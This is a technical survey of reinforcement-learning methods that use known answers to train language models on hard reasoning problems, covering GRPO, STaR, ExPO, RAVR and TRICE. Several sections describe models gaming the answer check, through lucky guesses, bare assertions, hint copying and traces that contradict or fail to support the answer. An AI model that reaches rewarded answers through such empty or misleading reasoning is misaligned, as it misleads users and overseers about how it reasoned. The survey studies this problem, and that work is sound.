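# Using known answers to guide reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems: STaR, ExPO, RAVR and related methods

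## Why training stalls on problems a model never solves, and what a known answer adds

A large language model that solves mathematics or science problems usually writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The usual way to improve this reasoning is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one (the reference answer), and training makes the attempts that matched more probable. Nobody has to write a worked solution or grade individual steps. But if no attempt is right, training has nothing to make more probable, and the model doesn't learn from that question.

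Since STaR in 2022, a family of methods has tried to get past this point by using the reference answer for more than grading, its only role in ordinary training. These methods show the answer to the model, or use it to weight reasoning traces, to obtain reasoning that reaches the right answer on questions the model rarely solves unaided. "Hard" here means hard for the model being trained. Most published tests use models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a problem too hard for one of them may be easy for a larger one.

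### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a very simple reward. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A rule-based checker gives one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the tags, regardless of the content of the reasoning. The developers did not use learned reward models at this stage because a model can learn to exploit them during long training runs. With this training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

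The algorithm behind that run is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question it samples a group of G attempts from the current model: 64 in the original experiments, 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Leaving the format reward aside, attempt i gets a reward r_i of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then scores the attempt against its own group. The score is the attempt's advantage:

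A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update changes the log-probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's advantage, so attempts that beat the group average become more likely and the rest less likely. A clip limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

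Suppose one of eight attempts is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO therefore magnifies a rare success when it divides by the standard deviation, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes. This effect requires at least one correct attempt.

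### When every attempt fails

Now let all eight attempts fail. The mean is zero, every numerator is zero, and the standard deviation is zero as well, which leaves zero divided by zero. Some implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, while others follow *DRIFT* (2026) and set the advantages of such a group to zero outright. Either way the reward contributes no gradient. As Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, point out, the only term left is the penalty, which pulls the model back towards its reference copy. (A group in which every attempt succeeds has the same zero gradient, but there the model has little left to learn.)

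If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all G independent attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that about 18.5% of groups are wasted this way when p = 0.1 and each group has 16 attempts. With p = 0.001 and 8 attempts, the share rises to 99.2%. This is the sampling barrier, where correct attempts are so rare that training on the model's own attempts gives practically no signal. Longer training alone does not help much. The *DeepSeek-R1* run made 1.6 passes over its data, or about 26 attempts per question. A question that stayed at p = 0.001 throughout would have had a 2.5% chance of yielding even one correct attempt.

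The chance that a group contains at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^G, doubles as a standard yardstick. Under the name pass@k it means the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that inserting an observed success rate into this formula gives too low a figure on average. Its remedy is to draw n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts picked from the n without replacement are all wrong:

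pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a large k, the measure can separate a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts from one it effectively never solves, which a group of eight cannot do. It also gave an early hint of what GRPO does and doesn't change. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over K attempts but left pass@K where it was. The team concluded that training had promoted correct answers already within the model's reach, with no gain in underlying ability.

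Groups without signal are common in real runs. *EP-GRPO* (2026) followed a GRPO run on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with eight attempts per question. In 58.77% of the 16,882 training steps, the rewards within a group were all equal, and the share rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late. That count includes both all-correct and all-wrong groups, and an improving model produces more all-correct ones, so the rise is weak evidence about hard problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) focuses on hard problems and calls those with pass@G near zero the "dead zone". On its hard split, standard GRPO solves only about 35% of problems at pass@16. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. A weaker checkpoint fails more problems outright, so this correlation would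 be expected whichever way the causation runs.

An all-wrong group gives GRPO no training signal because GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with a fixed reference, so that a right answer always counts +1 and a wrong one −1. An all-wrong group then pushes the model away from all of its attempts, and the paper proves that this push, on average, increases pass@G. But the theorem holds only if p, the probability that an attempt is correct, is above zero, and the average push is proportional to the gradient of p. That gradient equals p times the average gradient over correct attempts, so at p = 0.001 the useful part of the push is tiny compared with the noise from eight arbitrary failures. Penalizing eight wrong texts also doesn't indicate which of the countless other texts the model should write instead. Zhou and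 colleagues similarly argue in the ExPO paper that negative signals alone do little unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability.

### A test at exactly zero reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether a richer reward helps when a right-or-wrong reward gives no signal. They used a puzzle with adjustable difficulty. The model receives the edges of a star-shaped graph, in which several branches run out from a central node, and must write the path from the centre to a named tip. On graphs with ten branches of length ten, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path during training, with five attempts per question.

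They tried four algorithms:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO, which scores each reasoning step. It restarts the model several times from just before and just after the step and compares the success rates.
- Progress Rewards, which score steps in a similar way but let a different model, the "prover", do the restarting.
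- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards the model for getting at least one success in N attempts and so encourages varied attempts.

All four ended with a success rate of zero. VinePPO credits a step only if the step changes the success rate of the continuations. When every continuation fails, that rate is zero before and after the step, so the supposedly dense reward provides no more signal than the sparse one.

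Progress Rewards failed even when Prakash and Buvanesh supplied provers that could do the task. One prover reached about 65% accuracy on the hard graphs and gave nonzero credit to roughly 50% of steps, while another reached about 85% and gave nonzero credit to roughly 60%. The model's responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words, probably, the two researchers think, because the provers behaved too differently from the model they were scoring. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also drove the model into repetition, because its formula puts very large weights on failed attempts when failure is nearly certain, and the resulting gradients destabilised training. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model stabilised training but didn't produce a single success. All four methods did learn the task on small graphs with three branches of length three, where the untrained model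 succeeds about 20% of the time, so the methods can work.

Changing the training data did work. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of length five, the model learned to solve the hard graphs without any change to the algorithm. The choice of easier problem mattered. When the easier graphs had two branches of length five, the model learned to check only two branches. When they had five branches of length two, it learned to look the answer up in the edge list and never backtrack. In both cases the training reward stuck near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the mixture. Mixing all four kinds of graph in equal parts also worked, so practitioners don't have to guess the right difficulty in advance.

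The experiment used one puzzle and one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh re-implemented some of the baselines themselves, so the results with provers and with Best-of-N may partly reflect tuning. The result for step rewards estimated from the model's own continuations should hold on any task, since it doesn't depend on graphs. The remedy is harder to transfer because it needs easier problems that exercise the same skill, and a program can generate those for star graphs but not for an arbitrary olympiad question. Prakash and Buvanesh also excluded training on written solutions or traces from another source, to isolate the zero-reward case. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what one could do with the reference answer that comes with every question in such a dataset.

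### The trace as a hidden variable

A training set supplies the question x and the reference answer y*, but not the working that leads from one to the other. Statisticians call an unobserved link of this kind a hidden or latent variable, and they have standard tools for it. The model writes a trace z with probability π(z|x) and then an answer with probability π(y|x,z). The distribution π(z|x), over traces written with only the question in view, is the prior. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, define the utility of a trace as the probability that the model gives the reference answer after writing it:

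s(z) = π(y*|x,z)

Averaged over the prior, utility gives the model's overall chance of answering correctly:

μ = Σ_z π(z|x) s(z) = π(y*|x)

Which traces should one expect, given that the answer turned out right? Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior:

π(z|x,y*) = s(z) π(z|x) / μ

Each trace keeps its prior probability, multiplied by its utility relative to the average. Traces better than average gain weight and traces worse than average lose it. The mean utility under the exact posterior takes one more line, using the fact that the mean of a square equals the squared mean plus the variance:

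Σ_z π(z|x,y*) s(z) = Σ_z π(z|x) s(z)² / μ = (μ² + Var(s)) / μ = μ + Var(s)/μ

Because a variance cannot be negative, knowing the answer never lowers the mean utility, and it raises the mean whenever traces differ in utility. Zhou and colleagues prove the same inequality for ExPO. If each trace fully determined its answer, s(z) would always be 0 or 1, the variance would be μ(1 − μ), and the mean utility under the posterior would be 1.

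Utility, however, measures only what this particular model tends to answer after reading a trace, so a trace can score well without containing any valid argument. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) extends the result to any other quality S, provided S does not correlate negatively with utility under the prior. By the same algebra, the posterior mean of S is its prior mean plus Cov(s,S)/μ, so soundness or brevity improves under the posterior only to the extent that it correlates with reaching the answer.

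A language model gives nearly every text some probability, however small, so μ is above zero and the exact posterior exists even for a question the model has never been seen to solve. Sampling from that posterior is difficult. Rejection sampling draws from it exactly by keeping only the attempts that end in the reference answer, but each kept trace takes 1/μ attempts on average. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about rare behaviours in general. At μ = 0.001, each trace takes a thousand attempts on average, so the sampling barrier remains.

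### Four traces and their shares

An invented counting problem illustrates the reweighting. Its answer is 36, and the model writes only four kinds of trace. In trace A, the model sets up the right cases and counts them. In trace B, it makes the usual mistake of counting some cases twice and almost never reaches 36. In trace C, it gives up counting and guesses a plausible number, which is 36 one time in ten. In trace D, it simply asserts that the answer is 36.

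| Trace | Prior | Utility s | Prior × s | Share of exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound but rare | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 24% |
| B: usual wrong approach | 0.790 | 0.01 | 0.0079 | 21% |
| C: lucky guess | 0.199 | 0.10 | 0.0199 | 53% |
| D: bare assertion | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.0010 | 3% |

The products add up to μ = 0.0378, and dividing each product by μ gives the shares in the last column. Mean utility rises nearly eightfold, from 0.0378 under the prior to about 0.295 under the posterior, and the sound trace's probability rises from 1% to 24%. The lucky guess still has the largest share because the model writes it twenty times as often as the sound trace, which more than offsets its modest utility.

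More than half of this model's correct answers come from guessing, so any procedure that accepts traces based only on the final answer will accept guesses in the same proportion. Pass@k also counts a lucky guess the same as sound reasoning, as *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) observes. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) finds that guessing can inflate pass@k scores considerably on problems from the 2025 AIME.

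Trace D, a bare assertion, has the highest utility of the four and gains the most from the reweighting, a factor of 26. It still ends up with only 3% because its prior probability is very low, since the model almost never writes it unprompted.

That protection weakens with repeated reweighting. Suppose training makes the model match the posterior exactly, and a second round of reweighting starts from there with the same utilities. The sound trace (A) rises to about 73%, the lucky guess falls to 18%, and the bare assertion (D) rises to 9%. Because D's utility is slightly higher than A's, it gains on A by a factor of 1.11 each round and would overtake it after 22 rounds. Real training never follows this idealised path, but the arithmetic suggests that lucky guesses are a problem mostly early in training, while empty assertions become one later.

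### The evidence lower bound and the two directions of KL divergence

Since sampling from the exact posterior is expensive, the standard move in statistics is to work with an approximation q(z), any distribution over traces that one can sample from cheaply. Variational inference, the name for this approach, rests on a bound that holds whatever q is. Multiply and divide by q inside the formula for μ, then use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

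log μ = log Σ_z q(z) · [π(z|x) s(z) / q(z)] ≥ Σ_z q(z) log [π(z|x) s(z) / q(z)]

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It splits into two parts:

ELBO = (average of log s(z) over q) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first part rewards traces that lead to the reference answer. The second charges for traces that the model would be unlikely to write from the question alone. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, use a version of this bound that counts every acceptable way of writing the correct answer, and they also show how much the bound loses. Because π(z|x) s(z) equals μ times the exact posterior,

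ELBO = log μ − KL(q ‖ exact posterior)

So when the model is fixed, changing q to raise the ELBO brings q closer to the exact posterior, and the bound is tight only when the two are equal.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. With the exact posterior as the target, forward KL, KL(posterior ‖ q), averages over the posterior's traces and grows when q gives some of them too little probability. Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ posterior), is the version in the ELBO. It averages over q's own traces and grows when they are improbable under the posterior. Xun and colleagues therefore use forward KL to measure coverage and reverse KL to measure realism.

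Suppose q in the four-trace example always produces one kind of trace. If it produces only lucky guesses (C), the reverse KL is 0.64, but the forward KL is infinite because q never produces A, B or D. If it produces only the sound trace (A), the reverse KL is 1.44. The ELBOs are −3.92 for C, −4.71 for A, −4.84 for B and −6.91 for D, against a ceiling of log μ = −3.28. If an approximation collapses onto one trace under reverse KL, the lucky guess is therefore the best choice. The bare assertion (D) has the lowest ELBO despite its perfect utility, because the prior so rarely produces it.

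Forward KL has its own link to ordinary training. Minimising it with the exact posterior held fixed amounts to training the unaided model to imitate traces drawn from that posterior. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *In-Token Rationality Optimization* that, when the trace fully determines the answer, the gradient of this imitation equals the gradient of log μ, the log-probability of answering correctly. (When the trace leaves the answer partly open, a second term trains the model to give the right answer after the trace.) Imitating the exact posterior is therefore equivalent to directly improving the model's chance of being right, including by lucky guesses. The difficulty is again in obtaining samples, because forward KL needs them from the posterior, whereas reverse KL needs them only from q.

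### What a model samples when it sees the answer

STaR, ExPO and RAVR put the reference answer in the prompt, ask the model for reasoning that leads to it, and train on the resulting traces. These traces come from the answer-prompted distribution, but the identities above hold for the exact posterior. Papers in this area often write both as π(z|x,y*), which makes it easy to prove a result about one and then sample from the other. Lin and colleagues derive the gain in mean utility by Bayes' rule and then generate traces from a prompt that contains the answer. Zhou and colleagues do the same for ExPO, although they acknowledge in their proof that the model cannot directly generate the reverse conditional that Bayes' rule produces.

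The two distributions differ because a language model generates text from left to right. The exact posterior is defined over text in the order question, trace, answer, and it favors traces that reach the known answer. Putting the answer in the prompt changes the order to question, answer, trace. In ordinary writing, text that follows a stated answer often justifies it, and training does not force the model's probabilities for the two orders to agree. Zhu and colleagues call sampling from the true posterior infeasible and refer to an "estimated posterior" when they place the answer in the prompt. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) also notes the mismatch in position, and tells the model to make its reasoning look natural and self-derived so that it does not use the inserted answer as a shortcut. This shortcut, known as answer leakage, produces traces that would not work for a reader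 who lacked the answer.

The size of the gap for mathematical reasoning is hard to measure because doing so takes many true posterior samples. Xun and colleagues measured it for simpler behaviours. They drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, picked out rare behaviours such as profanity or a stray Chinese character, and compared the real samples with the output of methods that use less compute. Prompting took little compute, but it levelled off far from the posterior after about 100,000 model calls. In one comparison, a prompt selected from many candidates had forward and reverse KL of about 25. A model fine-tuned on true posterior samples had 3.1 and 4.3, but took nearly 200 times as many calls to build. These figures don't transfer to explaining why the answer to a maths problem is 36, but they show that a model asked for a certain outcome can produce it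 in ways quite unlike how it does when not asked.

The ELBO still holds when q is the answer-prompted distribution, because it holds for any q, though the bound may be loose. The identity for mean utility no longer holds, and imitating the traces is no longer equivalent to improving log μ. Suppose that, with 36 in its prompt, the model in the example wrote the bare assertion 50% of the time, the sound trace 30%, the lucky guess 15% and the usual wrong approach 5%. Mean utility would be about 0.79, far above the exact posterior's 0.295, even though half the traces contained no reasoning. The problem would show up in the ELBO, which would be −4.55, lower than for a q that only guessed.

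In principle, weighting each sampled trace by π(z|x) s(z) / q(z) corrects the mismatch and restores the exact posterior on average. In this example, the correction would cut the bare assertions from 50% to 3%, raise the lucky guess to 53%, and reduce the sound trace from 30% to 24%.

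## STaR: asking the model to justify the answer it missed

Putting the reference answer in the prompt begins with the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. In 2022, developers who wanted a language model to reason in steps had two main options. They could pay people to write thousands of worked solutions for fine-tuning, or they could put a few worked examples in the prompt, which usually gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning the model to output bare answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) needed only a few worked examples and a large set of questions with answers for STaR, because the model wrote the missing reasoning itself. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there, which they called rationalization.

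### One round of the loop

A round of STaR has five steps:

1. The model reads each question after a few worked examples and writes a trace and an answer. It decodes greedily, taking the most probable token at each position, so each question gets one attempt.
2. A program keeps the traces whose answers match the reference answer.
3. The model tries each missed question again with a hint. On multiple-choice questions, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option. The program keeps the new trace if the model ends on that option.
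4. The program deletes the hint and stores the question, trace and answer as if the model had solved the question unaided.
5. The developers fine-tune the original pretrained model on both sets of traces. The resulting model writes the traces for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, and stopped when accuracy levelled off. Without steps 3 and 4, the loop runs into the sampling barrier, because once the model stops solving new training questions, it has nothing new to learn from in the next round.

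Deleting the hint is essential because the model won't be given the answer when it is in use. But deleting it also creates the method's main risk, because the model learns to write, from the question alone, reasoning that it originally wrote with the answer in view.

### The filter as a policy gradient

Steps 1 and 2 come close to reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. Let J be the expected number of training questions the model answers correctly. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

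∇J = Σ_x E[ 1(y = y*) · ∇ log π(z,y|x) ]

The average is over the model's own attempts, and 1(y = y*) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term ∇ log π(z,y|x) is the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on that attempt would follow. Wrong attempts contribute nothing to the average, so discarding them and fine-tuning on the rest approximates a step up the gradient of J. Unlike GRPO, STaR never pushes the model away from failed attempts.

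Zelikman and colleagues name two approximations. STaR decodes greedily, which makes the estimate less noisy but may bias which traces the model explores, and it takes many gradient steps on the same batch. The restart adds a further mismatch, because the traces come from the latest model while the updates apply to the original one. Unlike rejection sampling, filtering greedily decoded traces also doesn't draw from the exact posterior. A model that would solve a question in one random attempt out of three may never solve it greedily.

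Filtering for correct answers can be enough, without hints, when the model already writes good traces some of the time. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a model that must multiply a string of +1s and −1s, after training on a mixture of bare answers and answers with worked steps. It proves that a round of STaR is equivalent to ordinary training on the same mixture in different proportions. Bare answers are right half the time. If worked answers are always right, each round of filtering raises the share of worked answers from p to 2p/(1 + p), so a share of 10% becomes 18%, then 31%, then 47%.

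### The hint as a proposal distribution

Rationalization is for questions on which the first attempt fails. Zelikman and colleagues suggest reading it as an off-policy estimate of the same objective, meaning that the attempts come from a distribution other than the one in training. Their proposal distribution, q, is the model with the hint in its prompt. To estimate ∇J correctly from such attempts, each one needs a weight:

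∇J = Σ_x E_q[ (π(z,y|x) / q(z,y)) · 1(y = y*) · ∇ log π(z,y|x) ]

STaR leaves out the ratio π/q and trains on every accepted trace equally. In the counting problem from the previous section, if the hinted model always ended on 36, bare assertions would keep their 50% share of the accepted traces instead of falling to 3%. (TRICE, a later method, corrects STaR by aiming at the exact posterior.)

Leaving out the ratio also has an advantage, because rationalization is useful for finding traces that the unaided model rarely writes, and the correct weights would make most of those traces count for very little. The sound trace, for example, had a probability of 1% without the hint and 30% with it, so the ratio would cut its weight to a thirtieth. Zelikman and colleagues observe that the model is already most confident in its greedy first attempts, so these provide a weaker gradient than the rationalized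 traces, at least in the first round.

However, checking the answer is a weaker test of the model's reasoning on the second attempt. The model no longer has to reach the answer by reasoning or luck, because it can copy the hinted answer from the prompt whatever its trace says.

### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They tested it on five-option questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), school word problems that take two to eight calculations (GSM8K), and whole-number addition.

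| Accuracy of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

These figures are now of historical interest. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh et al., 2025) reached 76% on GSM8K by running the loop without hints on Qwen 2.5 3B, a model half the size of GPT-J. In 2022, though, STaR's 72.5% on CommonsenseQA nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3's 73.0%, and GPT-3 is about 30 times larger than GPT-J.

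Rationalization raised accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set by 3.7 points, or about 45 of the 1,221 questions. The best runs kept the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning as well. Without them, rationalization helped more, raising accuracy by nine points, from 60.9% with the filter alone to 69.9%. Hints and worked examples therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit, perhaps a steady style of reasoning.

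In the addition task, the model writes out the sum digit by digit, with carries, before giving the total. At the start it solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums, and after one round with rationalization it solved 32%. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the written steps. Rationalization let the model learn several lengths at once, whereas with the filter alone it generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next. Part of the early jump may come from a longer first round. The rationalization run began with 300 training steps because hints gave it sums of every length to learn from. Without hints, that many steps made the model overfit to one-digit sums.

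### Why the hint helped less on word problems

The number of traces that passed the answer check largely explains the difference between CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. In the final CommonsenseQA run, first attempts supplied traces for 78.2% of the training questions, and hinted attempts added another 8.5%, or about two in five of the missed questions. On GSM8K, first attempts covered 28.2% of the training set and hinted attempts added 0.5%, or about 37 of 7,473 problems. GPT-J therefore produced an acceptable trace for fewer than one in a hundred of the GSM8K problems it had missed, even with the answer in its prompt.

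The GSM8K result is weak evidence about the value of rationalized traces, because the model trained on very few of them. The 0.6-point gain is about eight of the 1,319 test questions, which is within the noise, and the run with rationalization also had ten extra rounds.

The hint probably also helps more when the answer reveals more of the working. When the task is to add two numbers, each digit of the total is the result of one step, so the hint contains much of the scratchpad. On CommonsenseQA, the hint identifies the option, and the trace needs about one fact to connect the question to it. In a word problem, the final number doesn't reveal which quantities to combine or in what order, so a model that can't solve the problem forwards gets little help in working backwards.

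Stronger models do not always make better use of the hint. Koh and colleagues, working with newer models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, switched rationalization off for GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of word problems, because it "meaningfully degrades performance". They left it on for science, commonsense, causal and language-inference questions.

### A correct answer with an empty reason

Zelikman and colleagues collected traces that reached the right answer through poor reasoning. They call one common pattern "question implies answer". In an example from CommonsenseQA, the question is what someone might get from learning about science, and the options are a headache, seeing things differently, increased knowledge, accidents and an appreciation of nature. The model's trace begins with the premise that the answer must be something one would get from learning about science. Next comes the assertion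 that learning about science would increase knowledge, followed by the conclusion that the answer is increased knowledge.

The first sentence of the trace restates the question, and the second asserts that the chosen option fits. The trace gives no reason to prefer that option to the others. The same argument would support a different answer just as well if "increase knowledge" were replaced with "give an appreciation of nature". The trace still passes the filter because its utility is close to 1, since a model that has just written that science increases knowledge will almost certainly choose that option.

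The model's prompt contained a template for such traces. In one of its ten worked examples, the question is where Sammy would go to be where the people were, and the reasoning is that the answer must be a place with many people and that populated areas by definition have a lot of people. The hint makes the template easier to fill in. Zelikman and colleagues print ten rationalizations sampled at random from GPT-J before any fine-tuning, and three of them just restate the question and name the marked option.

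In some experiments, STaR included hinted examples in the training data so that the model would not lose its ability to rationalize. The model then learned that the hinted option was always right. When asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, it reasoned that people wait for flights at airports but answered "train station", the option the hint had marked.

The team also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank traces for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR model's trace above the untrained model's. But that STaR model had trained without rationalization, so the result doesn't cover traces written from hints. Zelikman and colleagues warn that STaR amplifies whatever reasoning scores well on a dataset, including social biases. They also warn that rationalization makes this worse by eliciting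 biased answers that the model might not have given without a hint.

### What the starting model needs

According to Zelikman and colleagues, the first round of STaR succeeds only if the model already does better than chance when prompted with worked examples. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve through STaR even on addition.

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes this condition more precise for a simplified loop without rationalization. It assumes that each problem takes a fixed number of steps, that each step has a fixed number of possible outcomes, and that the model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong outcomes. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the loop improves the model if the model beats chance at every step, or at every step but one. If the model is at chance on two or more steps, the loop doesn't change it.

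A two-step problem with two possible outcomes per step shows how the loop can repair a single step. Suppose the model gets the first step right 50% of the time and the second 60% of the time. It reaches the right answer either by getting both steps right (0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of attempts) or by making two errors that cancel (0.5 × 0.4 = 20%). Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. But the first step is right in 60% of the attempts that pass the filter, so training on them improves that step. The loop can therefore work even when the model's answers are no better than chance, as long as enough of the individual steps are. The share of accepted traces with cancelling errors also falls, from 40% in the first round to 31% in the second and 16% in the third.

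Chang and colleagues contrast this result with the standard guarantees for policy-gradient methods, which cover expected reward but not whether intermediate steps are right. However, the steps improve because the starting model is assumed to lean towards the correct ones. If each step starts out correct 40% of the time instead of 60%, accuracy is still 52%, because two errors cancel. By the same arithmetic, training then drives the model towards making both errors every time, so that it always reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. Real errors are also rarely spread evenly, since models tend to repeat the same mistake.

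The problem is worse when questions have fewer answer options. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. Guesses make up 23% of its correct answers with five options and 43% with two. Zelikman and colleagues note that STaR collects many poor traces on yes-or-no questions, and they leave filtering those traces as an open problem.

They also tried replacing the hint with more attempts at a higher temperature, which makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with the filter alone. More of the correct answers came from bad reasoning, and on addition the scratchpads gradually became meaningless. This finding may be specific to weak models. Koh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and their version of STaR still beat fine-tuning on answers alone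 in five of six datasets, although they did not compare temperatures.

### What "STaR" means as a baseline

Later researchers mostly kept the filter and dropped the hint. Koh and colleagues treat STaR as a synonym for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents it as sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, and extends the idea to traces that record a whole search, including dead ends.

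Many later versions also continue training from the latest model instead of restarting from the original. In the main experiments by Koh and colleagues, this change raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.8 points on five datasets, and from 53.4% to 94.2% on the sixth, CLadder, which contains yes-or-no causal questions. A weak result for STaR may therefore be due more to the restart than to the traces.

*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) includes rationalization in its description of STaR, but the baseline it tests omits that step, keeping only correct attempts and continuing training from the last checkpoint. On MATH, this baseline raised the accuracy of Qwen-3-8B from 45.9% to 49.5%, barely changed Llama-3-8B (from 13.3% to 13.5%), and lowered Qwen-3-1.7B from 41.4% to 38.2%. *EPICAR* argues that training only on successes makes models overconfident, but in its own measurements the average gap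 between confidence and accuracy grew in three of the six models and shrank in the other three.

*See, Think, Learn* (2025) keeps rationalization in its baseline, for questions about images. In one example, the STaR model is asked which animal has camouflage for a sandy desert, and it writes a trace that picks the polar bear, contradicting its own final answer. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate a competing method, but it is the same kind of failure as the airport and the train station. When a baseline only filters, as in the comparisons by Yeom and colleagues, its score isn't evidence for or against rationalization.

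## TRICE and GFlowNets: sampling from the exact posterior

STaR trains on every hinted trace that ends in the right answer, without weighting the traces to correct for the hint. Two other methods aim to sample from the exact posterior instead. TRICE, introduced in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023), stores one trace per question and keeps replacing it as the model changes. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses a technique called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to train a model to write each trace with its posterior probability.

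### Expectation-maximization with reasoning traces

Both methods build on expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a model with a hidden variable. EM alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the model fixed and finds the posterior over traces for each question. The M-step trains the model on traces from that posterior.

This works because the evidence lower bound (ELBO) can never exceed log μ. The E-step sets q to the exact posterior, which makes the two equal. The M-step then changes the model to raise the ELBO while keeping q fixed, so log μ must rise at least as much. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2025) proves the corresponding guarantee for expected reward.

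The guarantee covers only answers. In the counting problem, repeatedly reweighting the four traces was EM with both steps exact, and after the first round the model guessed more than half the time.

In practice, the E-step is the hard part. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) uses the simplest method, much like STaR without hints. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) draws several candidate traces and keeps one with probability proportional to its importance weight. TRICE spreads the search for a posterior sample over the whole training run.

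### How TRICE updates its stored traces

TRICE maximizes the average of log μ over the training questions. A trace here includes its final answer, so its utility is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each question, a "guide" writes a starting trace, which goes into a memory. The guide can be the same model with the reference answer in its prompt.
2. At each training step, the current model writes one new trace for each question in a batch, from the question alone.
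3. If the new trace reaches the right answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored trace stays.
4. A gradient step makes the stored traces more probable given only their questions. It skips any question for which the memory still holds a wrong trace.

The next stored trace depends only on the current one and a fresh draw, so the sequence is a Markov chain. Step 3 is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a general recipe for building a chain that settles into a chosen distribution. The rule accepts a proposal z̃ in place of z with probability

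min(1, [π(z̃,y\*|x) / r(z̃)] / [π(z,y\*|x) / r(z)])

where r is the distribution that proposals come from. TRICE uses the prior as r. The prior then cancels, which leaves min(1, s(z̃)/s(z)), the ratio of the two utilities. With utilities of 0 and 1, that means accepting every correct proposal and rejecting every wrong one while the stored trace is correct.

A more direct argument gives the same result. A correct proposal is an exact posterior sample, because drawing from the prior and keeping only successes is rejection sampling. If the stored trace is already a posterior sample, it is still one after a failed proposal. If it came from the guide, it remains after t proposals with probability (1 − μ)^t, and any replacement is a posterior sample.

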